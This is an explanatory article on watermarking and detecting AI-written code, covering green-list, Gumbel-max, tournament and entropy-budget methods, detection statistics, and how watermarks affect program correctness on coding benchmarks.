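# Detecting AI-generated code: watermarks, stylistic signals and keeping programs working

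## What it means to mark or recognise AI-written code

AI-written code is source code that a large language model produced, usually from a programmer's plain-language description of what the program should do. It is often impossible to tell the origin of a program from its text, because the same ten lines could come from a student, a textbook or a model. The company that runs the model can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the output and test for it later. Somebody outside the company can instead compare the code's style with what models and people usually write. A watermark is fairly easy to hide in prose, because a writer can often swap one word for another without losing anything. It is harder to hide in code, where one wrong symbol can stop the program from working.

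### How a model writes a program

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score $l_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{l_k} / \sum_i e^{l_i}$ (Yu, Liu and Li, 2026, *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*). These probabilities are the next-token distribution. The software usually draws one token from it at random, appends the token to the text and repeats the step until the program is complete. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather in which either "overcast" or "grey" would fit as the next word, and a random number determines which one appears.

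Code has such moments too, but fewer of them. Here is a Python function that counts the even numbers in a list:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The model could have named the first `total` `count`, `result` or `evens` equally well, and it had the same freedom with the loop variable `n`. After `for n`, however, Python's grammar allows almost nothing but `in`, and `numbers` is then the obvious choice for the task. The two later uses of `total` must match the first, or the function fails. The model could also have written the whole body as `return sum(n % 2 == 0 for n in numbers)`, and the first token or two of the body determine which structure it uses.

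Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is calculated in bits as $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to candidate token $i$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the model gives `count` a probability of 1/2 for the first variable name, `total` 1/4, and `result` and `evens` 1/8 each. The entropy is then 1.75 bits. If the model gives `in` 99% after `for n` and a single rival 1%, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits because the next token is almost certain.

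Yu and Liu's group sorted tokens by their role in the program and measured their entropy with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model for code. Names and literal values had consistently higher entropy than keywords, operators and brackets. *WaterMod* (2025) reports lower average entropy for programming problems than for continuing ordinary text. A watermark needs places where the model could plausibly have chosen a different token, so a typical program has less room for one than an essay of the same length.

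### Four sources of evidence about origin

A token watermark marks code invisibly while the model is choosing tokens. Where more than one token would work, a secret key influences which one the model picks. A detector with the same key then checks whether the choices in a file match the key more often than chance would explain.

A rewriting watermark is added to finished code. *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents one such system, SrcMarker, which renames variables and swaps constructs for equivalent ones. In the function above, `total` could become `evens` throughout, or `total += 1` could become `total = total + 1`, and each such choice can encode part of a hidden message, called the payload. The payload might identify the model or the owner, who may well be a person, since SrcMarker also works on human-written code. Payloads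 are short. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes a rewriting scheme with 24 bits, enough for about 16.8 million labels, and contrasts it with a token watermark that carries no message.

Stylistic detectors work on unmarked code, using its layout, naming, structure, or predictability to a language model. They need neither a key nor the provider's help. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that their accuracy is limited by how much machine and human writing actually differ. A watermark detector looks only for the signal of one particular key.

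The code's origin can also be recorded outside the code itself, for example in a log, a note in the project's history or signed file metadata.

These kinds of evidence do not all support the same conclusion. According to Anthropic, a positive result for Claude's watermark means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it cannot distinguish code that Claude wrote from code that it heavily edited. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the file, because code from another company's model, watermarked with a different key or not at all, would also test negative.

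### What "without breaking it" can mean

Watermark developers commonly promise that the marked program still works. This promise can mean at least four things, some much stronger than others.

The weakest is that the code parses, meaning that Python or a compiler accepts it as grammatical. If `total = 0` in the example is changed to `count = 0` and the other lines stay the same, the file still parses, but every call to the function ends in an error.

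The next check is whether the program passes its tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it covers only that input. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a fault that tests missed. ChatGPT had to write a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. Its code sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which in Python does not preserve order. The function passed all its tests in HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, but failed on two lists that each held 6, 8 and 1. When the team raised the average number of tests per problem from under 10 to 764, the largest drop in measured success rate among 26 models was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

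The third meaning is that the program behaves identically on every input. An edit that meets this standard is a behaviour-preserving change. The standard makes most sense when there is an original to compare with, as with a rewriting watermark or a refactoring (a change to the structure of code that should not change its behaviour). Newly generated code has no original, which is one reason studies of token watermarks rely on tests instead.

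Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured the gap between the second and third standards directly in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python programs, and to return the original if no safe change was possible. Then they ran the old and new versions on the same 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and counted any difference in output as a failure. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites changed what the program did. Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 (22%) passed every existing test. Most of the six models are old by now and newer ones may well do better, but the missed faults reflect the limits of the tests at least as much as those of the models. Even thousands of inputs don't cover every possible input. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with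 Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats a clean run as evidence of tested behaviour only, and a claim about every input needs a proof.

People can also disagree about what "behaviour" includes. In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026) count outputs, errors, externally visible state and timing. In one of their cases, Rope, a refactoring tool that doesn't use a language model, removed a small method from a class of word lists. The program still ran without errors, but the lists now held plain strings instead of `Word` objects, so any later code that relied on those objects could go wrong.

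The strictest meaning also requires the code to keep its public names and follow the project's conventions. Renaming `count_even` to `even_count` does not change what the function computes, but it breaks every other file that calls it by the old name. An oddly named private variable breaks nothing, but a maintainer may still reject it. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human work. Their reasons included poor style and disregard for the project's standards, as well as functional faults and damage to other code. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments, so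 the result does not establish a limit on what AI can do.

### Detection as a test with a threshold

A detector computes a score for a piece of code and flags the code if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a watermark's key divides the options at every free choice into two equal halves. Unmarked code will agree with the key about half of the time by chance. In a file with 100 free choices, 65 or more agreements would occur by chance in about two files out of a thousand, so such a file looks suspicious. In a file with 20 free choices, the same proportion is 13 agreements, but 13 or more would occur by chance in about 13% of files, so the evidence is too weak to accuse anybody. Short programs and programs full of forced tokens have this problem because they contain few free choices.

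Setting a detector's threshold means deciding which mistakes to accept. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 marked programs and 5 of 100 programs that people wrote. Its true-positive rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 5%. A higher threshold might lower these rates to 60% and 1%. The designer of a watermark can calculate the false-positive rate in advance by assuming that the code carries no mark. The developers of a stylistic detector have to estimate it from samples of human code, and the estimate may not hold for programmers whose style differs from the samples.

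AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen marked program scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting half. If three marked programs score 5, 3 and 1, and three unmarked ones score 4, 2 and 0, the marked program scores higher in six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores every marked program above every unmarked one gets 1.

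A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be of little practical use. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* tests STONE, a token watermark that leaves syntax tokens alone. STONE reached an AUROC of 0.869, but with the threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 42.8% of the marked programs, even though nobody had tried to remove the mark. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the more useful figure for anyone who plans to act on a detector's result.

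The usual measure of whether the code still works is pass@1, the share of generated programs that pass their tests at the first attempt. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the general formula. If $c$ of the $n$ programs that a model wrote for a problem pass, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

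averaged over all problems. With 6 correct programs out of 10, pass@1 is 0.6 and pass@2 is about 0.87. Two cautions apply when a study reports that a watermark left pass@1 unchanged. The measure stops at the second of the four standards above, since it depends on tests. It is also an average, so a watermark could spoil some programs and happen to improve as many others without moving the figure at all.

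### Who wants to know, and why

Teachers perhaps have the most immediate need to recognise AI-written code. Many of the 13 US computer science instructors interviewed in *To Police or to Guide* (2026) had tried to detect AI use by their students. Software that compares submissions for copying helps less than it used to, because a model does not give everyone the same answer. Several instructors therefore look for language features that the course has not covered. One applied this as a strict rule and marked down about half the class on the first homework for using a function the course had not taught. A student who had learned the function from a book would have lost the same marks. Others judge by how the code looks, and an instructor in *Editrail* (2026) found AI code too beautiful and concise for student work.

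Disputes over licences and ownership are another reason to detect AI-written code, though detection helps less here than one might expect. *The Chardet Controversy*, by the lawyer Heather Meeker, recounts a dispute from March 2026 over whether an AI rewrite of chardet, a widely used Python library for recognising character encodings, could carry a more permissive licence than the original. The maintainer openly described using Claude and argued that the new version was an independent work, in a defence that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. A detector would have added nothing, because the dispute was about what the code derived from, and the use of AI was already known.

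Programmers made a related complaint in court when they sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, claiming that the coding tools Copilot and Codex reproduced their work without attribution. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claim that the tools remove copyright information. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote for the court that the tools create new works that never contained this information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. Companies, by contrast, worry that they may not own what a model writes for them, and Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* describes businesses that now document their engineers' contributions for this reason.

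Some researchers want to trace harmful code to its source. Yang and colleagues are concerned with faulty or insecure code whose creator nobody can identify, and *MCGMark* (2024) describes a token watermark built specifically for malicious programs. Such a watermark can work only if the attacker uses a model that marks its output and then doesn't remove the mark.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has also required companies that provide the models to mark what their systems generate and make it detectable. Nemecek and colleagues interpret this requirement as covering code.

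## How a watermark in token choices works, and why code leaves it little room

A token watermark changes how the software draws each token. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides such a method into three parts. A generator turns the secret key and the preceding tokens into numbers that look random to anybody without the key. A sampling rule uses these numbers to pick the next token. A scoring function later recomputes the numbers from the key and the finished text, and measures how well the tokens agree with them. The detector usually needs neither the model nor the prompt, which helps because whoever checks a file rarely has the prompt. The main methods differ mostly in their sampling rule.

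### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method that most later work starts from. Before each token, the software seeds a random number generator with the key and the previous token. It then uses the generator to put a share $g$ of the vocabulary, often half, on a green list and the rest on a red list.

The simplest version bans red tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists will write a green token about half of the time, so 16 green tokens in a row would be strong evidence of a watermark. But the ban seriously damages predictable text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that "Obama" almost always follows "Barack". If "Obama" is red, the model must write something else. In Python, the same rule would forbid `in` after `for n` about half of the time.

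The version in common use adds a bonus $\delta$ to the raw score of every green token before the softmax. The probability of a green token $k$ becomes

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{l_k+\delta}}{\sum_{i \in \text{red}} e^{l_i} + \sum_{i \in \text{green}} e^{l_i+\delta}},$$

and a red token has the same denominator but only $e^{l_k}$ on top. A bonus of 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. Suppose the model gives the names `total` and `count` a probability of 1/2 each. If one is green and the other red, the green one now has an 88% chance. Half of the time both names land on the same list and the bonus makes no difference. Averaged over keys, the model writes a green name about 69% of the time.

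When one token is nearly certain, the bonus can do little to make a green choice more likely. In the earlier case, `in` has 99% and a single rival has 1%. If `in` is red and the rival green, the rival's chance rises to about 7%. If the colours are the other way round, it falls to about 0.1%. Averaged over all keys, the rival's chance is 2.3%, more than double the original 1%, yet the chosen token is green only 52% of the time. The bonus therefore adds almost no detectable signal here, and if the rival is a syntax error, it makes the program more likely to break.

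The detector counts the green tokens, $G$, among the $T$ tokens of the text and computes

$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{T g (1-g)}}.$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of chance fluctuations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when $z$ exceeds 4, which should happen to about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. That figure depends on the lists behaving independently, and Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that a single fixed key can produce many more false alarms than the theory predicts.

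In their own test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue news articles for about 200 tokens. With half of the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2, the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most misses were passages with low entropy, such as text the model had memorised or a string of match times in different time zones. They also proved a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens. It depends on what they call spike entropy,

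$$S = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + c\,p_k}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-g)(e^\delta-1)}{1+g(e^\delta-1)},$$

which is smallest when one token has all the probability. For such a token the bound comes out at exactly $g$, the same share of green as in unmarked text.

### The same length in prose and in code

Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that a person and a model would complete some code in the same way, and give the example of a one-line loop that sums an array. Nothing would distinguish the two completions, and any different token would probably look strange.

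A calculation shows how much this matters. Let half of the vocabulary be green, and take 200 tokens of marked prose of which 70% are green, about the rate that a bonus of 2 produces at choices between two equal options. Then $G = 140$ and

$$z = \frac{140-100}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 5.7.$$

Chance alone would produce a score this high in fewer than one passage in 100 million.

Suppose the model had a free choice at only 40 of the 200 tokens in a piece of code. Of those 40, 70%, or 28, are green. At the other 160, the model writes the forced token whatever its colour, so about half, or 80, are green by chance. The total is 108, which gives $z = 8/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.1$. About 13% of unmarked files would score at least as high.

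The forced tokens add noise but no signal. A detector that scored only the 40 free tokens would get $z = (28-20)/\sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$, which about 0.6% of unmarked files would reach. This is much better, though still far below 4.

More generally, let $f$ be the share of free tokens and $r$ the share of those that are green. With $g = 0.5$, the expected score is

$$z = 2\left(r-\tfrac12\right) f\sqrt{T} \quad\text{or}\quad z = 2\left(r-\tfrac12\right)\sqrt{fT},$$

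depending on whether the detector scores every token or only the free ones. At the rates above, $z$ reaches 4 after about 2,500 tokens of code in the first case and about 500 in the second. Even then the detector would miss roughly half of the marked files, because 4 is only the average. If the share of free tokens halves, the required length doubles for a detector that scores only free tokens and quadruples for one that scores everything.

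It is difficult to tell which tokens were free. *TextSeal2*, a report from Meta (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), uses a second language model to estimate the entropy at each token, and gives low-entropy tokens as little as a tenth of the full weight. The weights don't depend on the key, so they can't create a false match with it. On 200-token answers to everyday questions, the various watermark detectors caught 4 to 23 percentage points more of the marked texts with this weighting. But the second model is given only the finished text, not the original prompt, which may have prescribed a variable name that looks like a free choice.

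Repetition further reduces the number of tokens a detector can score in code. If a pair of tokens such as `range(` happens to be green, a file that uses it thirty times would gain thirty green tokens from one chance result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated sequence once, which may leave considerably fewer than 500 tokens to score in a 500-token file.

### Gumbel-max sampling

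Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, took a different approach that leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the random draw. He recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he proposed it soon after he began a leave at OpenAI, before ChatGPT came out.

For every candidate token $k$, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number $R_k$ between 0 and 1. It then writes the token with the largest value of $R_k^{1/p_k}$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives that token. In the earlier choice of a variable name, the probabilities were 1/2 for `count`, 1/4 for `total`, and 1/8 each for `result` and `evens`. If their numbers are 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the four values are $0.3^2 = 0.09$, $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, $0.5^8 \approx 0.004$ and $0.6^8 \approx 0.017$, so the software writes `total`. Different preceding tokens would have produced different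 numbers and perhaps a different name.

The exponent makes the probability of choosing token $k$ exactly $p_k$ when the $R_k$ are uniformly random. Sander and colleagues explain this as a race in which token $k$ runs a lane of length $-\ln R_k$ at speed $p_k$, and the first token to finish is chosen.

The detector doesn't have the probabilities, but it can recompute $R$ for the token that appears in the text. Winning tokens tend to have a large $R$, so the detector gives each token in the text a score of $-\ln(1-R)$ and adds up the scores. For `total` the score is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$. In unmarked text the average score per token is 1. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) shows that when the vocabulary is large, the best possible test for a single token depends almost entirely on $R$, which supports scoring tokens by $R$ alone.

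How much the score rises depends on the choice that the model had. If $m$ tokens are equally likely, the one with the largest $R$ wins, and its score is the largest of $m$ independent scores with an average of 1 each. The expected value of that maximum is

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m.$$

When only one token is possible ($m=1$), its expected score is 1, the same as in unmarked text, so it adds no evidence. A choice between two equally likely tokens raises the expected score by 0.5, and a choice among four raises it by $\frac12+\frac13+\frac14 \approx 1.08$.

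For the same 200 tokens of code, this method gives an expected surplus of 20 if each of the 40 free tokens is a choice between two equally likely options. The sum of 200 unmarked scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$, so the surplus is about 1.4 standard deviations, or 3.2 if the detector scores only the free tokens. These results are slightly better than the green list's 1.1 and 2.5, and the method doesn't raise the chance of a wrong token.

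Aaronson's Gumbel-max scheme replaces the randomness in token choices, so it needs some randomness to work with. Most software has a setting called temperature and divides the raw scores by it before the softmax. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token and the Gumbel-max mark disappears, but a green list can still work because it changes the scores themselves. Low temperatures above zero weaken the Gumbel-max mark because they leave less randomness. The choice among four variable names, for example, has 1.75 bits of entropy at a temperature of 1, but only about 1.2 bits at 0.5.

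### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament. With $m$ layers, the method in principle draws $2^m$ candidates from the next-token distribution, and the same token can appear many times. In each layer, every token has a value of 0 or 1 that depends on the key and the preceding tokens. The candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and a random draw settles ties. The last candidate left becomes the next token. Thirty layers would need about a billion candidates, so the software instead calculates how each layer changes the probabilities. Nemecek and colleagues explain that the detector recomputes the values for each token in the text and takes their mean.

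One layer is enough to see where the signal comes from. If the two candidates are the same token, the match has no effect, and the winner's value is 1 half of the time. If they differ, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so its value is 1 three quarters of the time. Two draws give the same token with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, so the expected value is

$$\frac12 + \frac14\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big).$$

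The next table compares the three rules at four kinds of choice. Its first row also gives the averages for unmarked text.

| The model's choice | Entropy | Green tokens, bonus of 2 | Mean Gumbel-max score | Mean value after one tournament layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 0 bits | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99% against 1% | 0.08 bits | 52% | 1.05 | 0.505 |
| Two equal options | 1 bit | 69% | 1.5 | 0.625 |
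| Four equal options | 2 bits | 81% | 2.08 | 0.69 |

More layers strengthen the mark, although each adds less than the one before because fewer different tokens remain. Matches of two leave the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys, because each candidate is equally likely to win. Matches of three distort them. If `in` fills two of the places and its rival the third, the rival wins five times in twelve instead of one time in three. A single layer of such matches would raise the rival's overall chance from 1% to about 1.24%, and further layers would raise it more. SynthID-Text can run with or without this distortion, and the distorting setting gives the stronger signal.

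### What "distortion-free" guarantees

*TTMark* (2026) and Sander and colleagues define a method as distortion-free if the next-token distribution, averaged over all possible keys, is exactly the model's own. Gumbel-max sampling meets this definition, as do OpenAI's textGrain and SynthID-Text with two candidates per match. A green list doesn't, since it raised the average chance of the token competing with `in` from 1% to 2.3%.

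Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's report on textGrain, explained what "averaged over all possible keys" means in an interview with 樊晓丽 (Fan Xiaoli, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In his example, a model is about to describe the weather and gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% probability each. Half of the keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The two words remain equally likely over all keys, although they are not under any one key. A company that uses a single key relies on changes in context for the averaging, since the same key makes "warm" more likely after some words and "cold" more likely after others.

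This average can hold for each token but fail for a whole response. Sander and colleagues point out that the same few preceding tokens recur often in code, and a method that reuses the same random numbers each time will make the same kind of choice each time. In long passages of reasoning that a model wrote before answering, they found that 34% of positions repeated an earlier three-token context when the task was a Python problem, compared with 16% for everyday questions. One remedy is to draw the token normally whenever a context repeats. This restores the distribution of the whole response but leaves those tokens unmarked.

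For a programmer, the useful guarantee is the one for a whole response. Under it, every possible program is exactly as likely with the mark as without it. The program is therefore just as likely to compile, pass its tests or contain a security hole, and the expected pass@1 doesn't change. The proof covers only the mathematical method, so a mistake in a company's implementation could still do harm.

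The guarantee does not cover several responses taken together. With plain Gumbel-max sampling and one key, the same prompt produces the same answer every time. In the earlier example, with 6 correct programs out of 10, this would lower pass@2 from about 0.87 to 0.6, because the second attempt would always copy the first. A developer who asks for another try after a failure would notice this, even though no single answer has become worse. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) guarantees an unchanged distribution only up to a maximum amount of generated text.

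### textGrain's entropy budget

The watermark that OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) uses a method called textGrain, which lets the key use up at most a fraction $\beta$ of the model's randomness, measured as entropy, at each token. Plain Gumbel-max sampling uses all of it, because the key fully determines the token. In Li's weather example, a key that tilts the coin to 70–30 leaves 0.88 bits of entropy, so it uses up only 12% of the original bit. To use up half, it would have to tilt the coin to about 89–11.

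Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the procedure. The key and the preceding tokens first sort the vocabulary into $B$ blocks and fill a table of $B$ rows and $m$ columns with random scores $G_{bj}$. The software then looks for a joint distribution $\pi$ of blocks and columns that makes the expected score

$$\sum_{b,j} \pi(b,j)\,G_{bj}$$

as large as possible, under two conditions. Each block must keep the total probability that the model gave it and each column must have a probability of $1/m$. Also, the link between block and column may use no more than $\beta H$ of information, where $H$ is the entropy of the next token. The key then selects a column, and the software draws a block from that column and a token from that block with fresh randomness. Over all columns, each token gets back its original probability, so the method is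 distortion-free.

A budget of one half lets the watermark key use half of the entropy at each token. That is 0.875 bits for a variable name with 1.75 bits of entropy, but only 0.04 bits for `in`, which has 0.08. The budget therefore shrinks automatically at tokens where a change could easily break the code, but those tokens also provide less evidence of the watermark.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that this design makes the watermark harder to detect in predictable text. Suppose the most likely token always has a probability of 99%. Ignoring constant factors, the best possible detector would need on the order of 100 tokens for Gumbel-max and 10,000 for textGrain. Gumbel-max is easier to detect because it occasionally picks an unlikely token, which requires a random number so close to 1 that chance is a poor explanation. The result applies to very long texts and a table with a fixed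 number of columns. The advantage also depends on a more sophisticated detector than the usual sum of scores, which gives Gumbel-max no such advantage over textGrain. The researchers also constructed a toy method that uses the same amount of entropy and remains detectable, so the entropy budget alone doesn't explain textGrain's disadvantage.

Other companies have found simpler ways to keep answers varied. TextSeal2 blends the key's random numbers with fresh ones before the Gumbel-max race. A blend with a correlation of about 0.81 uses roughly half the entropy. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a system that picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request.

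### Paying in correctness or in detection

A designer of a green-list watermark can compensate for short or predictable code by raising the bonus, but this makes mistakes in the program more likely. Suppose a function has 100 tokens at which the right choice has a probability of 99.9% and a fatal mistake 0.1%. Without a watermark, about 10% of such functions contain at least one mistake. A bonus of 1 raises this to about 12%, and a bonus of 2 to about 21%. In the test on news articles, the detector caught 76.7% of the marked passages with the smaller bonus and 98.4% with the larger one. The designer could also keep the bonus small and wait for longer files, but that doesn't help with detecting a ten-line function.

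A distortion-free watermark avoids the extra mistakes but is harder to detect. Tsur, Long and colleagues report in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that even across model output in general, one token has more than half of the probability in over 90% of cases. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarking methods at three levels of entropy and found none that performed consistently across all three.

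Better engineering can help, but only up to a point. *TTMark*, for example, marks tokens in pairs, so that a free choice at either token contributes to the signal. But Sander and colleagues proved that no distortion-free method can collect more evidence from a token than the entropy the key uses up at that token. A short function with 12 free choices between two equally likely options, and no other freedom, has 12 bits of entropy, so even a perfect method could only produce a match that occurs by chance once in 4,096 files. Gumbel-max sampling extracts only about 0.28 bits from each of these choices, or 3.3 bits in all, which makes a mark about ten times as likely as before the test.

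## Experiments with token watermarks on code

Since 2023, researchers have tried to get more evidence out of code without breaking it, and most began with the choice of which tokens to mark. In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested the plain green list, which adds its bonus at every token, on StarCoder, an open code model. In one HumanEval problem, the model's first choice after `return` was `sum`, as in the human solution. The key had put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list, so the model wrote `mean` and the program failed.

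SWEET, an alternative to the plain green list, calculates the entropy before each token and adds the bonus to green tokens only if the entropy exceeds a threshold. The detector recalculates the entropies and counts green tokens only at those positions. SWEET is the same as the plain green list when the threshold is zero, but a very high threshold leaves the detector with too few tokens to count.

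A stronger mark is easier to detect but breaks more programs, so a fair comparison has to hold either detectability or correctness roughly constant. The next table gives each method's best pass@1 at an AUROC of about 0.9 or more. MBPP contains short beginner-level Python problems, and DS-1000 contains tasks that use data-science libraries.

| Benchmark | pass@1, no mark | pass@1, every token marked | AUROC | pass@1, SWEET | AUROC |
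|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 0.904 | 32.6% | 0.943 |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 0.930 | 33.2% | 0.906 |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 0.944 | 18.8% | 0.924 |
| HumanEval in C++ | 29.4% | 25.9% | 0.887 | 29.0% | 0.904 |
| HumanEval in Java | 31.5% | 9.5% | 0.947 | 22.6% | 0.969 |

Marking every token reduced the number of working programs by between an eighth and two thirds. SWEET avoided most of this loss on HumanEval, but still reduced the number by more than a quarter on DS-1000 and in Java. These results come from the best of many settings that Lee and colleagues tried on the same problems, so a watermark configured in advance would probably do somewhat worse. SWEET detected only 55% of the marked MBPP programs, even at a false-positive rate of almost 5%.

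SWEET's detector has to run a language model to recalculate the entropies, and in the main tests it also had the original prompts. When Lee and colleagues replaced these with generic prompts, such as an empty function header, detection got worse but was still better than with the plain green list.

They also tried the distortion-free method of Kuditipudi and colleagues. It left pass@1 on HumanEval practically unchanged, at 33.6%, but its AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing. The low temperature that helps a model write correct code left too little randomness for the method to work. Raising the temperature to 1 increased the AUROC to 0.733, but at that temperature only 18.3% of the programs passed their tests even without a watermark.

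### Uncertain tokens that a program depends on

SWEET is based on the assumption that high-entropy tokens, where the model's prediction was uncertain, are safe to change. *Marking Code Without Breaking It* (Kim, Park and Han, 2025) disputes this. They sorted Python tokens into keywords, whitespace, types, delimiters, operators and everything else, and measured the entropy of each group with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Keywords had the highest average entropy, but a wrong keyword can easily change what a program does.

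This seems to contradict Yu and Liu's group, who used a smaller model from the same family and found more entropy in names and literal values than in keywords. The way the tokens were grouped may explain the difference. Kim's last group of tokens includes the later parts of long names and names the program has already used, which are usually easy to predict.

A high-entropy keyword also isn't necessarily fragile. In the earlier function that counts even numbers, the body could begin with `return` or `total`, and either can lead to a correct program. Keywords were also rare among the tokens that SWEET selected. On HumanEval+ (HumanEval with many more tests), 12.6% of its selected tokens belonged to the syntax groups, and about 9% of those were keywords. Most of the rest were delimiters and whitespace.

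Kim and colleagues' own method, STONE, first draws a provisional token. If that token belongs to one of the five syntax groups, the software draws the final token without any bonus. Otherwise it adds the bonus to the green tokens and draws again. Suppose `in` has a 99% chance of being drawn and a variable name has a 1% chance. The bonus applies only in the 1% of cases where the provisional token is the name. A bonus of 2 raises the name's overall chance from 1% to about 1.01%, compared with 2.3% under the plain green list.

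STONE does not protect against a wrong variable name. Suppose the correct token, `numbers`, has a probability of 99% and `total` has 1%. Neither is a syntax token, so the watermark still raises the probability of `total` to 2.3%, as before. The loop `for n in total` is grammatical Python, but it crashes because `total` is a number.

The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. MBPP+, like HumanEval+, is the original benchmark with more tests.

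| Method | MBPP+ pass@1 | MBPP+ AUROC | HumanEval+ pass@1 | HumanEval+ AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 57.1% | – | 59.5% | – |
| Plain green list | 49.9% | 0.831 | 57.3% | 0.523 |
| Same mark, entropy-weighted detector (EWD) | 49.9% | 0.965 | 57.3% | 0.730 |
| SWEET | 50.2% | 0.867 | 57.4% | 0.710 |
| STONE | 57.1% | 0.982 | 58.7% | 0.777 |

On MBPP+, STONE avoided a loss of about seven points. Its lead over SWEET on HumanEval+ is 1.3 points, or about two of the 164 problems, which is too small to mean much on its own. But STONE also had the highest pass@1 in C++ and Java, and again when Kim and colleagues repeated the Python tests with Llama-3.1-8B. In the two green-list rows, EWD's large gain in AUROC didn't reduce correctness, because EWD leaves the generation step alone and gives uncertain tokens more weight in detection.

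STONE's detector can recognise syntax tokens from the text alone and needs neither a language model nor the prompt. It scored the HumanEval+ programs in under 5 seconds, while SWEET's detector took about 35 seconds.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a combined score, STEM, so that researchers could rank watermarks by one number:

$$\text{STEM} = \alpha\,C + \beta\,D + \zeta\,I, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\zeta = 1.$$

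Here $C$ is pass@1, $D$ is the AUROC, and $I$ is 1 minus the relative change in the code's perplexity caused by the watermark. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the code. With equal weights, STONE scores 0.781 on HumanEval+ and the plain green list scores 0.694.

STEM has a serious weakness, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance but still adds to the total. Code with no watermark would score $(0.595 + 0.5 + 1)/3 \approx 0.698$ on HumanEval+, slightly more than code with the green-list watermark. The three separate figures are therefore more informative than their average.

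### Signal in the comments

A model asked for a function often adds comments or an explanation in English, and the watermark covers those words too. In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured how much this extra text helps detection. They generated HumanEval answers with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and ran the detectors on both the whole answers and the code alone. SWEET detected 87.2% of the whole answers but only 16.5% of the code-only versions. EWD's detection rate fell from 87.2% to 20.7%.

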